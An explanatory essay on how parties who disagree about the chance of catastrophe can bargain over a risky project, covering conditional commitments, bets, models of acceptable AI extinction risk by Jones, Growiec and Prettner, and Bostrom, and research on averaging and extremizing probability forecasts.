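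Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* repeats political scientist James Fearon's observation that two states with perfect information should always prefer to settle on terms that roughly match each side's chance of winning rather than go to war. But opponents may also disagree about that chance. If A thinks it has a 90% chance of proceeding alone and B thinks A's chance is 50%, no lottery between their plans is acceptable to both.

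B could try to improve its offer. Money alone may not work, because parties who share values care what it achieves, not which of them holds it. B could instead help reduce the cost of the safeguards, but A would adopt them willingly only if that cost fell below 0.036. Or B could give way on a different decision where A thinks B is too cautious.

### Promising to stop if the test gives a warning

A and B can also make their choice depend on the test, which flags most dangerous systems and some safe ones. Suppose A promises to proceed unless the test flags the system. This is a conditional commitment, a promise made in advance to hold back if a stated observation occurs. A values the plan at

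0.998 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.002 × 0.1 × (−19) ≈ 0.79,

and B values it at

0.8 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 × (−19) = 0.26.

Both prefer it to holding back. They could also use safeguards if the result is clear and hold back after a flag.

| Plan | Value to A | Value to B | Product of gains over holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.209 |
| Proceed unless flagged | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.207 |
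| Safeguards unless flagged | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.236 |

Nash's rule ranks the last of these three plans highest. An equal-weight linear average would score it at 0.49, below the simple promise at 0.53. Bargaining again gives more influence to the worried party.

B needs a promise from A only if B must give up its veto before the test. This could happen if the test requires a finished system and A will control the system by then. After a clear result, both want to proceed. After a flag, A still values proceeding at 0.82, while B values it at −9.6. If A is free to change its mind, it will proceed whatever the result, so the test has no value to either of them.

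B should therefore refuse the deal if it sees more than an 8% chance that A would break the promise and proceed after a flag. The quality of the test matters too. If the test still flags 20% of safe systems, it must catch at least 83% of dangerous ones for the promise to be worth anything to B. Whoever chooses the test, or decides what counts as a flag, can make the promise worthless without breaking it.

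A could post a bond worth more than 0.82, which it would lose if it proceeded after a flag. But if the bond went to B, which shares A's goals, A might not mind losing it. A reader of MBlume's post saw a similar problem with the doctors, and suggested that one doctor could promise to cooperate and threaten to destroy the medicine if the other did not. A safer arrangement would give a third party control over whether the project can start. B could also hold that control, since it too wants to proceed after a clear result, but it might also use it to demand safeguards.

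The promise can also include conditions for restarting the project. After one flag and one clear result, B's credence would be about 12%, still too high for B to agree to proceed. A second clear result would lower it to 1.7%, and B would agree. These figures are based on the assumption that the tests err independently. If A and B settle the conditions in advance, A has less reason to break the promise when a flag looks like a false alarm.

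### Bargaining before the evidence arrives

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo show that parties can lose a great deal by waiting for evidence before they bargain. Suppose two experts can keep the current medical treatment, worth 0, or adopt one of two new ones. One new treatment would bring a gain of 1 and the other a loss of 3. Each expert is 90% sure which is better, but they favour different ones. A study will identify the better treatment with 90% reliability.

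If the experts agree in advance to follow the study, the expected result is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, whichever treatment is really better. If they bargain afterwards, the expert whose favourite lost now gives each treatment a 50% chance of being better, expects a result of −1 from the winning treatment, and vetoes it, so they keep the current treatment and get 0. That expert would give up the veto only if the study favoured the winning treatment by more than 27 to 1, while the agreement made in advance requires only 3 to 1.

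Bargaining after the study is therefore worse for both experts, as it would be for an expert with any other beliefs about the treatments. The two doctors who both defect make the same kind of mistake. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo find that groups that bargain after seeing the evidence generally react too little to it, because bargaining then gives more weight to whoever is least convinced.

Agreements in advance are often unrealistic because the parties have to plan for every result and resist later attempts to renegotiate. But some institutions already use them. Research journals and government agencies increasingly require scientists to say how they will analyse their data before they see it.

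### Swapping risk models

Linch (2021), in *Epistemic Trade*, suggests that people who can't agree might act on each other's beliefs. In Linch's example, Alice thinks COVID-19 spreads mainly through the air, but she finds masks so unpleasant that she can wear one in only about 70% of the situations she considers dangerous. She finds washing her hands easy, though she thinks it pointless. Bob thinks the disease spreads mainly from surfaces, but he finds washing his hands a burden and wearing a mask easy. They respect each other's judgment equally, and neither has been able to persuade the other. Linch argues that both may be better off if Alice washes her hands and Bob wears a mask.

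This may not be a trade. Alice and Bob live far apart and each cares only about their own health, so Bob's mask doesn't benefit Alice. If she is sure that surfaces are harmless, the swap leaves her unprotected. If she thinks Bob is as likely to be right as she is, she already has a reason to wash her hands, whatever Bob does. A reader made this point by suggesting that each of them give both models a 50% chance, which would lead to the same behaviour.

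Linch answers this kind of objection by arguing that if people could adopt any respected person's model without giving something in return, they would choose whichever one required the least of them. Needing a partner for the swap makes this harder. Linch offers this as an intuition, without proof. He gave the core idea about a 60% chance of being true.

The trade would be clearer if Alice and Bob shared an office. Alice would then believe that Bob's mask protected her, and Bob would believe that Alice's clean hands protected him. Each could gain without changing their beliefs, as the two doctors do when they both cooperate.

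### Betting on a catastrophe

Parties who disagree about a probability can usually find a bet that both expect to win. If B bets on catastrophe, it can't collect its winnings after the world has ended, so A can pay B first. Suppose A gives B 1 unit of money now, and B returns 1.1 if the project goes ahead and no catastrophe has occurred by an agreed date. B puts the chance of having to repay at 80%, so it expects to return 0.88 and gain 0.12. A puts that chance at about 99.8%, so it expects to get back about 1.098 and gain 0.098. Leaving interest aside, both expect to gain from any repayment between about 1.002 and 1.25.

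In effect, A has made B a loan. B wants the money before the catastrophe and will probably spend it by then, so A may have trouble getting it back. B also has no reason to bet with A if a bank will lend on better terms.

A large enough bet could even buy B's agreement to proceed without safeguards. Suppose A and B also care about their own wealth, measured in the same units as the project. A pays B 12.8 at the start, and B returns 12 if the project ends safely. Including the project itself, the deal is worth about 0.14 to A and 0.20 to B, so both accept. But the project is as dangerous as before, and whatever one wins from the bet, the other loses. They agree only because each expects to gain from the deal as a whole, much as the two groups in Mongin's story agreed on a bridge for opposite reasons. Anyone else who shares B's credence still expects to lose 3 and receives no payment.

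Parties can also bet with influence. In a 2024 comment on Linch's post, Ozzie Gooen suggested that people who expect AI to arrive quickly and be dangerous could make a deal with other lobbyists, asking for more say in the specific situations they fear and giving up some influence in more ordinary ones. One advantage is that the parties can settle the bet when the situation first appears, before any catastrophe. The promise to proceed unless flagged works much the same way. A controls the decision after a clear result and B controls it after a flag, and A thinks a flag is less likely than B does.

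### Acting on a probability one does not believe

In all these bargains, each party judges the plan by its own probability of catastrophe. B can accept safeguards while still believing that the risk without them is 20%. But if A and B agree to act on a group probability of 2.2%, and have only the original two options, B must help carry out a plan that it expects to result in a loss of 3.

Someone who values integrity may think B should refuse. If the project ended in catastrophe, B could hardly excuse itself by pointing to a formula it had never believed. Linch quotes someone named Caleb as saying that people who swap models risk becoming the kind of person who acts against their beliefs. Caleb thought that some people can do this and others can't.

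Eder distinguishes a member's own credence from the group's working figure. This suggests that a member could act on the group's figure without pretending to believe it, as long as the group doesn't present it as what everyone believes. A committee member who loses a vote can likewise help carry out the decision without pretending to agree with it. Elkin and Pettigrew also judge methods of combining opinions partly by the practical purposes they serve.

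B may still have a reason to adopt the rule if it covers many decisions. Suppose the rule would also settle ten later matters, and B expects to gain 0.4 from each. If those gains were certain, they would total 4, and the rule would be worth 1.0 to B after subtracting the expected loss of 3 on the project. If a catastrophe would prevent the later decisions, the rule is worth only 0.2. B could reasonably accept the group figure for ordinary business and make an exception for decisions that might end the partnership.

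Philosophers have tried to show that a group probability can also be a good compromise when judged by accuracy. Sarah Moss proposed that the parties choose the probability with the highest expected accuracy, averaged across their points of view. If inaccuracy is measured by squared error and each party gets equal weight, this is the linear average of their probabilities. J. R. G. Williams treats the choice as a bargain in *Solving the epistemic bargaining problem* (2020). Each member keeps their own credence and considers a "team credence" worse the further it is from that credence. Each also has a breaking point, beyond which they would rather have no team credence.

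Williams applies Nash's rule. If two members have the same amount to lose from failing to agree, and enough that both would accept any figure between their credences, the result is the linear average. If one has less to lose, the result is closer to that member's credence. Suppose A would accept any figure within 20 percentage points of its own credence, and B any figure within 40 points. The team credence is then about 4.5%, just below the 5% threshold, so the group proceeds. If B's limit were also 20 points, the team credence would be 10.1% and the group would hold back. B's greater wish for a shared figure changes the decision, although it is not evidence of how dangerous the project is.

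The number of members who hold a view matters less under Williams's rule than under an average, because any member can block an agreement. If two people are certain that a claim is true, a third is certain that it is false, and all three have the same amount to lose, the team credence can be 0.60 instead of the average of 0.67.

These proposals suit members who value the group's figure for its accuracy, such as scientists writing a joint report. A and B care about the figure mainly because it determines what happens to the project, and 0.1% and 4.9% lead them to the same act, so they would do better to bargain over the plans themselves. Moss's approach has the further difficulty that its result depends on the order of averaging and updating. Members might try to agree on the order in advance, but Staffel shows that such agreements are not stable over time. A group credence, like a conditional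 commitment, may therefore need something to hold the parties to it.

Eder's own proposal gives B a better reason to respect the group's figure. She proposes that the parties combine their evidence and, separately, their ways of reasoning from it. In an example from her earlier work with Peter Brössel, a theoretical physicist trusts an experimental physicist to gather data but not to interpret it. A single weight on the experimentalist's overall opinion can't reflect both judgments. If A and B first pool their evidence and then average what each would conclude from all of it, B at least knows that the figure reflects everything B has seen. B may still think A's reasoning is bad, in which case the integrity objection remains.

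### Consent under pressure

A bargain may be unfair even if A and B both freely accept it based on their own estimates. When A has an 80% chance of proceeding alone, B agrees to a lottery from which it expects to lose 1.5, because it considers the alternative worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay contrasts such bargains with the common intuition that everyone deserves an equal say.

One remedy would be to ignore threats when setting the default. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* illustrates the problem using the CoCo solution, a bargaining rule that takes account of how much harm each side could do to the other. Under this rule, a player who gains an option that it doesn't care about, but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, should be able to demand $500 for not using it. Weerahandi and Zidek exclude bluffs and threats from the start. However, this would do little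 for B. A thinks the project is a good idea and would go ahead even if B didn't exist, so its plan to proceed isn't a threat meant to extract a concession.

B can accept such a deal and still object to A's power to impose it. Refusing on principle would, by B's own estimate, leave B and everyone else B worries about worse off. But if A defends the deal by saying that B consented, B's best reply is that A could have offered better terms. A might owe B a share in the decision even though A could proceed without B, especially if A's advantage comes from having started early or ignored the risk.

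### People outside the bargain

A catastrophe would usually harm people who had no part in the agreement. Suppose someone who lives near the project gains 0.1 if it goes well and loses 19 in a catastrophe. With the safeguards, the probability of catastrophe is 0.02% by A's estimate and 2% by B's. The project is then worth about 0.10 to this resident by A's estimate and −0.28 by B's. B still wants to go ahead because it gets the full benefit. The safeguards benefit both parties by their own estimates, but a resident who agrees with B's estimate has reason to oppose the agreement.

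A and B could answer that they can't ask everyone, and there are good reasons not to require unanimous consent. If every resident had a veto, one frightened person could stop any project, and those who would have benefited would lose without having been consulted either. Someone must also speak for people who don't yet exist. But these reasons don't justify leaving the residents out, since A and B could give them a representative, pay them for the risk or move the project.

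Payment works less well when the catastrophe would kill the recipients or leave nobody able to pay. Residents facing that risk might prefer a fixed limit on it, set before A and B start to bargain. A limit of 1% would rule out the safeguarded project by B's estimate but allow it by A's, so the residents would also need to say whose estimate counts.

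## Models of how much catastrophic risk is worth taking

A group probability is useful only if the group also knows its decision threshold. For A and B the threshold is 5%, because a catastrophe would be 19 times as bad for them as success would be good. Parties deciding about advanced AI have to work out that ratio by putting values on economic growth, longer lives and human survival. Economists and philosophers have built models to do this, and the resulting thresholds range from 97% to about 0.001%.

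### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones admits that the annual risk is "completely made up" and uses it only to illustrate the trade-off.

Let g be the growth rate, δ the annual risk and u(c) the utility of living with consumption c. Death has a utility of zero. The planner chooses the number of years, T, that maximises

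e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives, and the second is the utility of the survivors' consumption, which starts at c₀. One more year of use costs δ × u(c) in expected utility and brings in g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. The planner stops when the cost equals the benefit, which happens when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

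The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. The planner therefore runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

How rich that is depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if γ is 1 (log utility), by three quarters if γ is 2, and by seven eighths if γ is 3.

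| γ | Rise in consumption | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, the value of a year of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption. For that value to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. This takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. If γ is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, and it reaches 10 when c is only 11/7.

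The one-in-three figure depends on the annual risk, which Jones made up. At 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never starts the AI, even with log utility. At lower annual risks, the log planner runs the AI for longer and accepts a larger total risk, which approaches 63% as the annual risk approaches zero. But if γ is 2, the same formula gives a total risk of at most about 5.4% at any annual risk. So the contrast between log utility and higher risk aversion does not depend on the made-up number.

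### A cutoff for a single gamble

A and B face a single decision, and Jones has a second model that fits it better. Here the planner adopts the AI once, and everyone dies immediately with probability δ. If U₀ is the total value of the future without AI and U₁ its value with AI that works, adopting is worthwhile when (1 − δ)U₁ is greater than U₀. The cutoff is therefore

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

This is the usual threshold, gain / (gain + loss), because the gain is U₁ − U₀ and the loss is U₀, the whole value of the future without AI.

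Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. Impatience and ordinary mortality together reduce the weight of future utility by 2% a year. If γ is 2, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. A future spent at that maximum would be worth 7/0.02 = 350. Growth without AI gives 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325, and growth with AI gives 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even an AI that made consumption infinite overnight would add only 25 to the 325, which gives a cutoff of 7.1%.

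| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The last column shows that a cutoff of a few percent applies only if AI makes people richer without making them live longer. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. If γ is 2, this raises the greatest possible value of the future by a third, from 350 to about 467. The value grows proportionally less than life expectancy because the planner discounts later years, but the increase is still far larger than the 25 that infinite consumption would add. A planner with γ = 2 who thought AI had a 50% chance of halving mortality would have a cutoff of about 19%. The cutoff therefore depends partly on factual beliefs about AI's benefits, which parties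 may also disagree about.

### A stricter planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much lower thresholds with a similar calculation. Their planner considers transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. Consumption would grow by 30% a year with it and 1.75% without it, and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. If the AI's goals turn out to conflict with human survival, everyone dies at once. With log utility the planner tolerates a 45% chance of this. With γ = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%, and with γ = 2 it is about 0.001%. (One passage in the paper has 0.0028% for the middle case, but the table and the discussion both have 0.28%.)

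For γ = 2, Jones's cutoff was 4.9%, several thousand times higher. Most of the gap comes from the level of consumption at which life is worth no more than death. Growiec and Prettner set this level at subsistence, and their results correspond to a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, as if people now spent $47,000 a year and could survive on one dollar. With γ = 1.5, such people already have 99.5% of the utility that unlimited consumption could bring, so AI can add very little. Faster growth can't explain the gap, because it should make the planner more willing to take risks.

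If subsistence cost a dollar a day instead of a dollar a year, the same formula would give a limit of about 5.4% for γ = 1.5 and 0.4% for γ = 2. The 0.28% figure is therefore sensitive to the assumed cost of subsistence. The limit would still be high under log utility and would still fall steeply as γ rises.

A planner who tolerates a large risk may still pay a great deal to reduce it. In the same model, a planner with log utility would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The 45% limit comes from comparing risky AI with no AI, while this payment comes from comparing risky AI with safe AI. Deciding whether to adopt A and B's safeguards involves the second comparison, so even a party with a high risk threshold may want them.

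### Counting only people now alive

Jones's planner adds up the utility of future generations as well as the present one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for separate work. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine.

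In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence might hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the chance of universal death is x, launching now increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years instead, the limit would be 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

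This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the present death rate of 1 in 40 a year, m₁ the later rate of 1 in 1,400, and r the rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch as soon as the risk drops below

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Each year of delay gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying before they can benefit, so waiting makes sense only while safety research is reducing the risk of catastrophe fast enough to compensate.

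| Yearly reduction in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

The option of waiting can lower the threshold from 97% to 3.4%, even for people who care only about their own lifespans. Discounting future years at 3% also lowers it, to about 44% when safety research makes no progress. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a capable system exists, when researchers can study that system directly. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and that the models alone do not support any particular policy.

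People alive today also have different interests. Bostrom argues that those who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones's first model gives a rough estimate of the effect of wealth. If γ is 2, someone with average American consumption would start using the AI only if the annual risk were below 1.7%. The limit is 4% for someone who consumes half as much and 0.8% for someone who consumes twice as much.

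### Objections to leaving out future people

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, where readers disputed its starting point. One objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives, including happy children, a world that doesn't end, and perhaps a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have these wishes, but replied that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and that AI might help people understand the world better. He left the wish for the world not to end to a separate analysis of extinction risk.

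A second reader compared the approach to asking what someone should do if they wanted to stay alive and didn't mind killing others. This reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago as a result. Bostrom had already told the first critic that he does not regard the view as correct on its own, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view. Another participant defended the view as a fair description of most people, who care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends.

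Counting future people can greatly lower the threshold in the simple calculation. Suppose that, for each person now alive, humanity's survival would bring F years of life to people not yet born, and that successful AI would not change F. Success still gains 1,360 years per living person, but extinction now loses 40 + F, so the threshold is 1,360/(1,400 + F). It drops to 5% when F is 25,800, or about 350 future lives of 73 years each per living person. At the present rate, that many births would take roughly 20,000 years.

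But AI might lengthen future lives too. In Jones's example, the same number of people are born each year, and AI would permanently double everyone's lifespan. A planner who counts all generations equally would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that gain. So counting future people doesn't always lower the acceptable risk when the alternative is never to build AI.

Whether the parties count future generations or only people alive now matters more when they can wait. If humanity could otherwise expect to last a million years, a ten-year delay takes up one part in 100,000 of that future, and even a tiny reduction in risk would justify it. Bostrom acknowledges this point, which he made in 2003. But for people with 40 years left to live, the same delay is a serious loss.

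### Limits without a calculation of benefits

Some people state a maximum acceptable risk without weighing it against any gain. The best-known example comes from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists wondered in 1942 whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had led the project's Chicago laboratory. By her account, he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put the chance slightly lower.

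Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied this in 1976, writing that there had never been such a probability because the calculations showed that ignition was impossible. Compton gave no number in his 1956 memoir, where he wrote that the bomb must never be made unless the physicists firmly concluded that it could not explode the air or the sea. Some later accounts change the limit to one in three million, which is nine times stricter. The story is therefore weak evidence of what the physicists calculated, but it has influenced discussion of AI. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues named the probability of losing control of advanced AI the "Compton constant", and Tegmark urged companies to calculate it.

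Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested that an acceptable risk of extinction from AI would be about one in 100 million a year. Over a century, that is one in a million, a third of the limit that Buck reported. It is also small compared with the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Growiec and Prettner estimate that if humanity faced only these natural dangers, it could expect to survive for at least a few hundred thousand years and perhaps millions, which means an annual risk of up to a few in a million.

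In an expected-value calculation, a limit of three in a million would imply that a catastrophe is about 333,000 times as bad as success is good. Supporters of such limits may reject that kind of calculation because they think nobody has the right to gamble with the lives of people who haven't agreed to it. They may also think extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, but Jones concedes that many people would disagree and might want lower cutoffs. Bostrom would reply that about 170,000 people already die every day, so a limit on the risk from AI alone ignores the deaths that a delay would allow.

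### When the choice of average matters

A and B's credences of 0.2% and 20% have a linear average of 10.1% and a geometric average of 2.2%. The two averages lead to different decisions only if the threshold lies between them, which happens when the loss from a catastrophe would be between about 9 and 45 times the gain from success. The table applies the thresholds from this section to A and B's credences.

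| Source and assumptions | Threshold | Who would proceed | Linear average (10.1%) | Geometric average (2.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, launch now or never | 97% | Both | Proceed | Proceed |
| Growiec and Prettner, log utility | 45% | Both | Proceed | Proceed |
| Jones, γ = 1.01 | 35% | Both | Proceed | Proceed |
| Jones, γ = 2, mortality halves | 29% | Both | Proceed | Proceed |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 4.9% | A only | Hold back | Proceed |
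| Bostrom, risk halves every year | 3.4% | A only | Wait 1.6 years | Proceed |
| Jones, γ = 3 | 1.9% | A only | Hold back | Hold back |
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1.5 | 0.28% | A only | Hold back | Hold back |
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 2 | 0.001% | Neither | Hold back | Hold back |
| Compton's reported limit | 0.0003% | Neither | Hold back | Hold back |

The choice of average changes the decision in only two of the ten cases. In six, A and B would make the same decision without any averaging, even though one thinks catastrophe is a hundred times as likely as the other does.

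A dispute stated in probabilities may therefore be about values. If two people both put the probability of catastrophe at 3%, but one uses Jones's cutoff for γ = 2 and the other uses his cutoff for γ = 3, they will disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. Evidence about the danger will resolve their disagreement only if it moves their shared estimate below 1.9% or above 4.9%.

They could find this out by asking each other how low, or how high, the probability would have to be to change their minds. If both say 5%, the dispute is about probabilities, and averaging their estimates might settle it. If one says 35% and the other says 2%, they could agree on any probability in between and still want different things, so they can then ask why their thresholds differ. Evidence about medicine might settle whether AI would lengthen lives, but it can't settle how much future people should count,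 and it can't fully settle γ. Economists estimate risk aversion from the choices people make about their own money, and Growiec and Prettner warn that it is not obvious how such choices relate to humanity's willingness to risk extinction. They also expect a few political leaders or company executives to make the decision, and think these people are unusually willing to take such risks.

Parties with different thresholds can still look for a plan that suits them both. The safeguards in the earlier example reduce the payoff by 0.3 and cut the risk tenfold. Someone with B's credence of 20% would prefer the safeguarded project to holding back if the loss from a catastrophe was less than 34 times the gain, that is, if their threshold was above about 2.9%. Two people who share that credence but have thresholds of 3% and 35% could therefore both accept the safeguarded project, even though only the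 second would proceed without the safeguards.

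## Experiments on combining forecasts and on conflicting advice

Even if A and B agree on a threshold, they may want evidence that an average of their credences is likely to be accurate. Forecasting tournaments provide some, because researchers collect probabilities for events such as elections and, once the outcomes are known, compare how different averages would have scored. The theorems don't provide this evidence, since they concern only whether a group is consistent and respects its members.

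The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### Why averaging reduces error

On this measure, linear averaging always beats picking a member at random. If the project ends in catastrophe, A scores 0.996 and B scores 0.640, for a mean of 0.818, while the average of their forecasts, 10.1%, scores 0.808. If the project is safe, their mean score is 0.020 and the averaged forecast scores 0.010. On any single event, either A or B does better than the averaged forecast, but over many events the averaged forecast can beat both because their errors partly cancel.

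Suppose each of n forecasts differs from the best possible estimate by a shared error b and an independent error with variance σ². The expected squared error of their average is then

b² + σ²/n.

If the shared error is 5 percentage points and the independent error is typically 20 points, one forecaster is typically off by about 21 points and the average of 16 forecasters by about 7. Adding more forecasters cannot bring the typical error below 5 points.

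*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) looked for this pattern in the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast geopolitical events over four years in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The study used yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days. Thirty days before the outcome, averaging the probabilities of untrained people who worked alone improved the Brier score by about 0.07 by removing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 by adding bias and discarding information. Enlarging the crowd from 5 people to 75 helped only slightly and did not remove the bias.

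The added bias arises because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best estimate is 2%, a forecaster can be at most 2 points too low but up to 98 points too high, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. Satopää and colleagues almost eliminated this bias by averaging on a scale without limits, similar to the log odds that geometric averaging uses. If the gap between A and B were only random error of this kind, their geometric average of 2.2% would be a better estimate than their arithmetic mean of 10.1%.

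### Pushing the average away from 50%

A group can also correct the pull towards 50% by extremizing, which means moving its average closer to 0 or 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which multiplies the log odds by a. If a is 2, 60% becomes 69% and 90% becomes 98.8%.

Their other reason for extremizing is that forecasters who know they have seen only part of the evidence give cautious figures. Taking the mean, median or geometric average of these figures doesn't account for how much stronger the separate pieces of evidence are when combined.

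Baron and colleagues tested the formula on 80 questions from the first year of the same project, when almost 2,000 people took part. For each question, they divided the forecasters into a more expert and a less expert half, based on how they rated their own expertise.

| Forecasters | Average | Brier score | Best value of a | Brier score after extremizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 0.187 | 2.43 | 0.148 |
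| More expert | Median | 0.176 | 1.78 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 0.196 | 3.08 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 0.184 | 2.34 | 0.153 |

The median scored better than the mean before extremizing but worse afterwards. However, Baron and colleagues chose each value of the extremizing parameter a in hindsight, to give the best score on these same questions. They also left out one question on which the mean was on the wrong side of 50%, where extremizing makes the forecast worse. A group that has to choose a in advance should therefore expect a smaller gain. In later work they found cases where the best value of a was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

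Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, extremized the geometric average instead, using forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. According to a forum post, *aggregating forecasts*, this beat the mean, the median and some more elaborate methods, and the best factor lay between 1.161 and 3.921. Factors in that range would turn A and B's geometric average of 2.2% into anything from 1.2% to about one in three million.

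The base rate, which is the probability the group would give the event before seeing any specific evidence, matters here too, as it did when the parties multiplied their odds. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) suggests that moving an average probability towards 0 or 1 improves it only if the base rate is 50%. Otherwise the group should move the average away from the base rate.

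| Method for A and B | Probability of catastrophe | Choice at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 10.1% | Hold back |
| Linear average, pushed away from 50% (a = 2.43) | 0.5% | Proceed |
| Geometric average | 2.2% | Proceed |
| Geometric average, pushed away from 50% (a = 3) | 0.001% | Proceed |
| Geometric average, pushed away from 1% (a = 3) | 9.9% | Hold back |

The last two rows use the same average and the same factor, but their results differ almost 10,000-fold. Researchers can estimate the base rate in a tournament from the share of questions that resolved "yes", but nobody can do this for an unprecedented catastrophe. A and B might well disagree about the base rate too.

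Extremizing also assumes that the members hold different evidence. In the 2022 study, the most accurate statistical method overall was a Bayesian one that estimates how much of a disagreement reflects separate evidence and extremizes accordingly. But when most of the forecasters had worked in the same team, plain averaging on the scale without ends did better, because the Bayesian method treated leftover noise as separate evidence. If A and B have already shared everything they know, they have little reason to extremize.

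### Combining language models

Language models now produce enough forecasts for researchers to compare averages on a much larger scale. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 models in 16 overlapping groups, using ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects forecasts of real events. All the models in a group had answered the same set of at least 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Peng and colleagues set aside the most accurate model in each group, combined the others in pairs, and checked how often a pair did at least as well as that model. The table covers all 1,121 pairs.

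| Method | As good as the group's best model | As good as both members of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fitted weights | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Geometric, fitted weights | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Linear, equal weights | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Geometric, equal weights | 4.6% | 61.5% |

With equal weights, the choice between linear and geometric averaging mattered little, and more than a third of the pairs scored worse than their better member. Weights fitted to past results helped much more. They did not have to sum to one, so they could also correct a pair whose forecasts were generally too high or too low. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair with fitted linear weights matched or beat the best model. This overstates what a user could achieve without knowing in advance which pair to choose.

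Going from two models to five brought little further improvement, perhaps partly because the models make similar errors. Peng and colleagues cite 2026 work which found that forecasts from leading models can be highly correlated, and that weaker but more varied models can improve an average more. Someone who asks five leading models about a risk may therefore get something closer to one opinion than to five independent ones.

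### Cooke's performance weights

Peng and colleagues could fit their weights to hundreds of resolved questions. Roger Cooke's method, the Classical Model, usually relies on about ten. Governments and agencies have used it for questions about nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease, where data are scarce.

An analyst first asks the experts about quantities in their field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the experts give a middle estimate and a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

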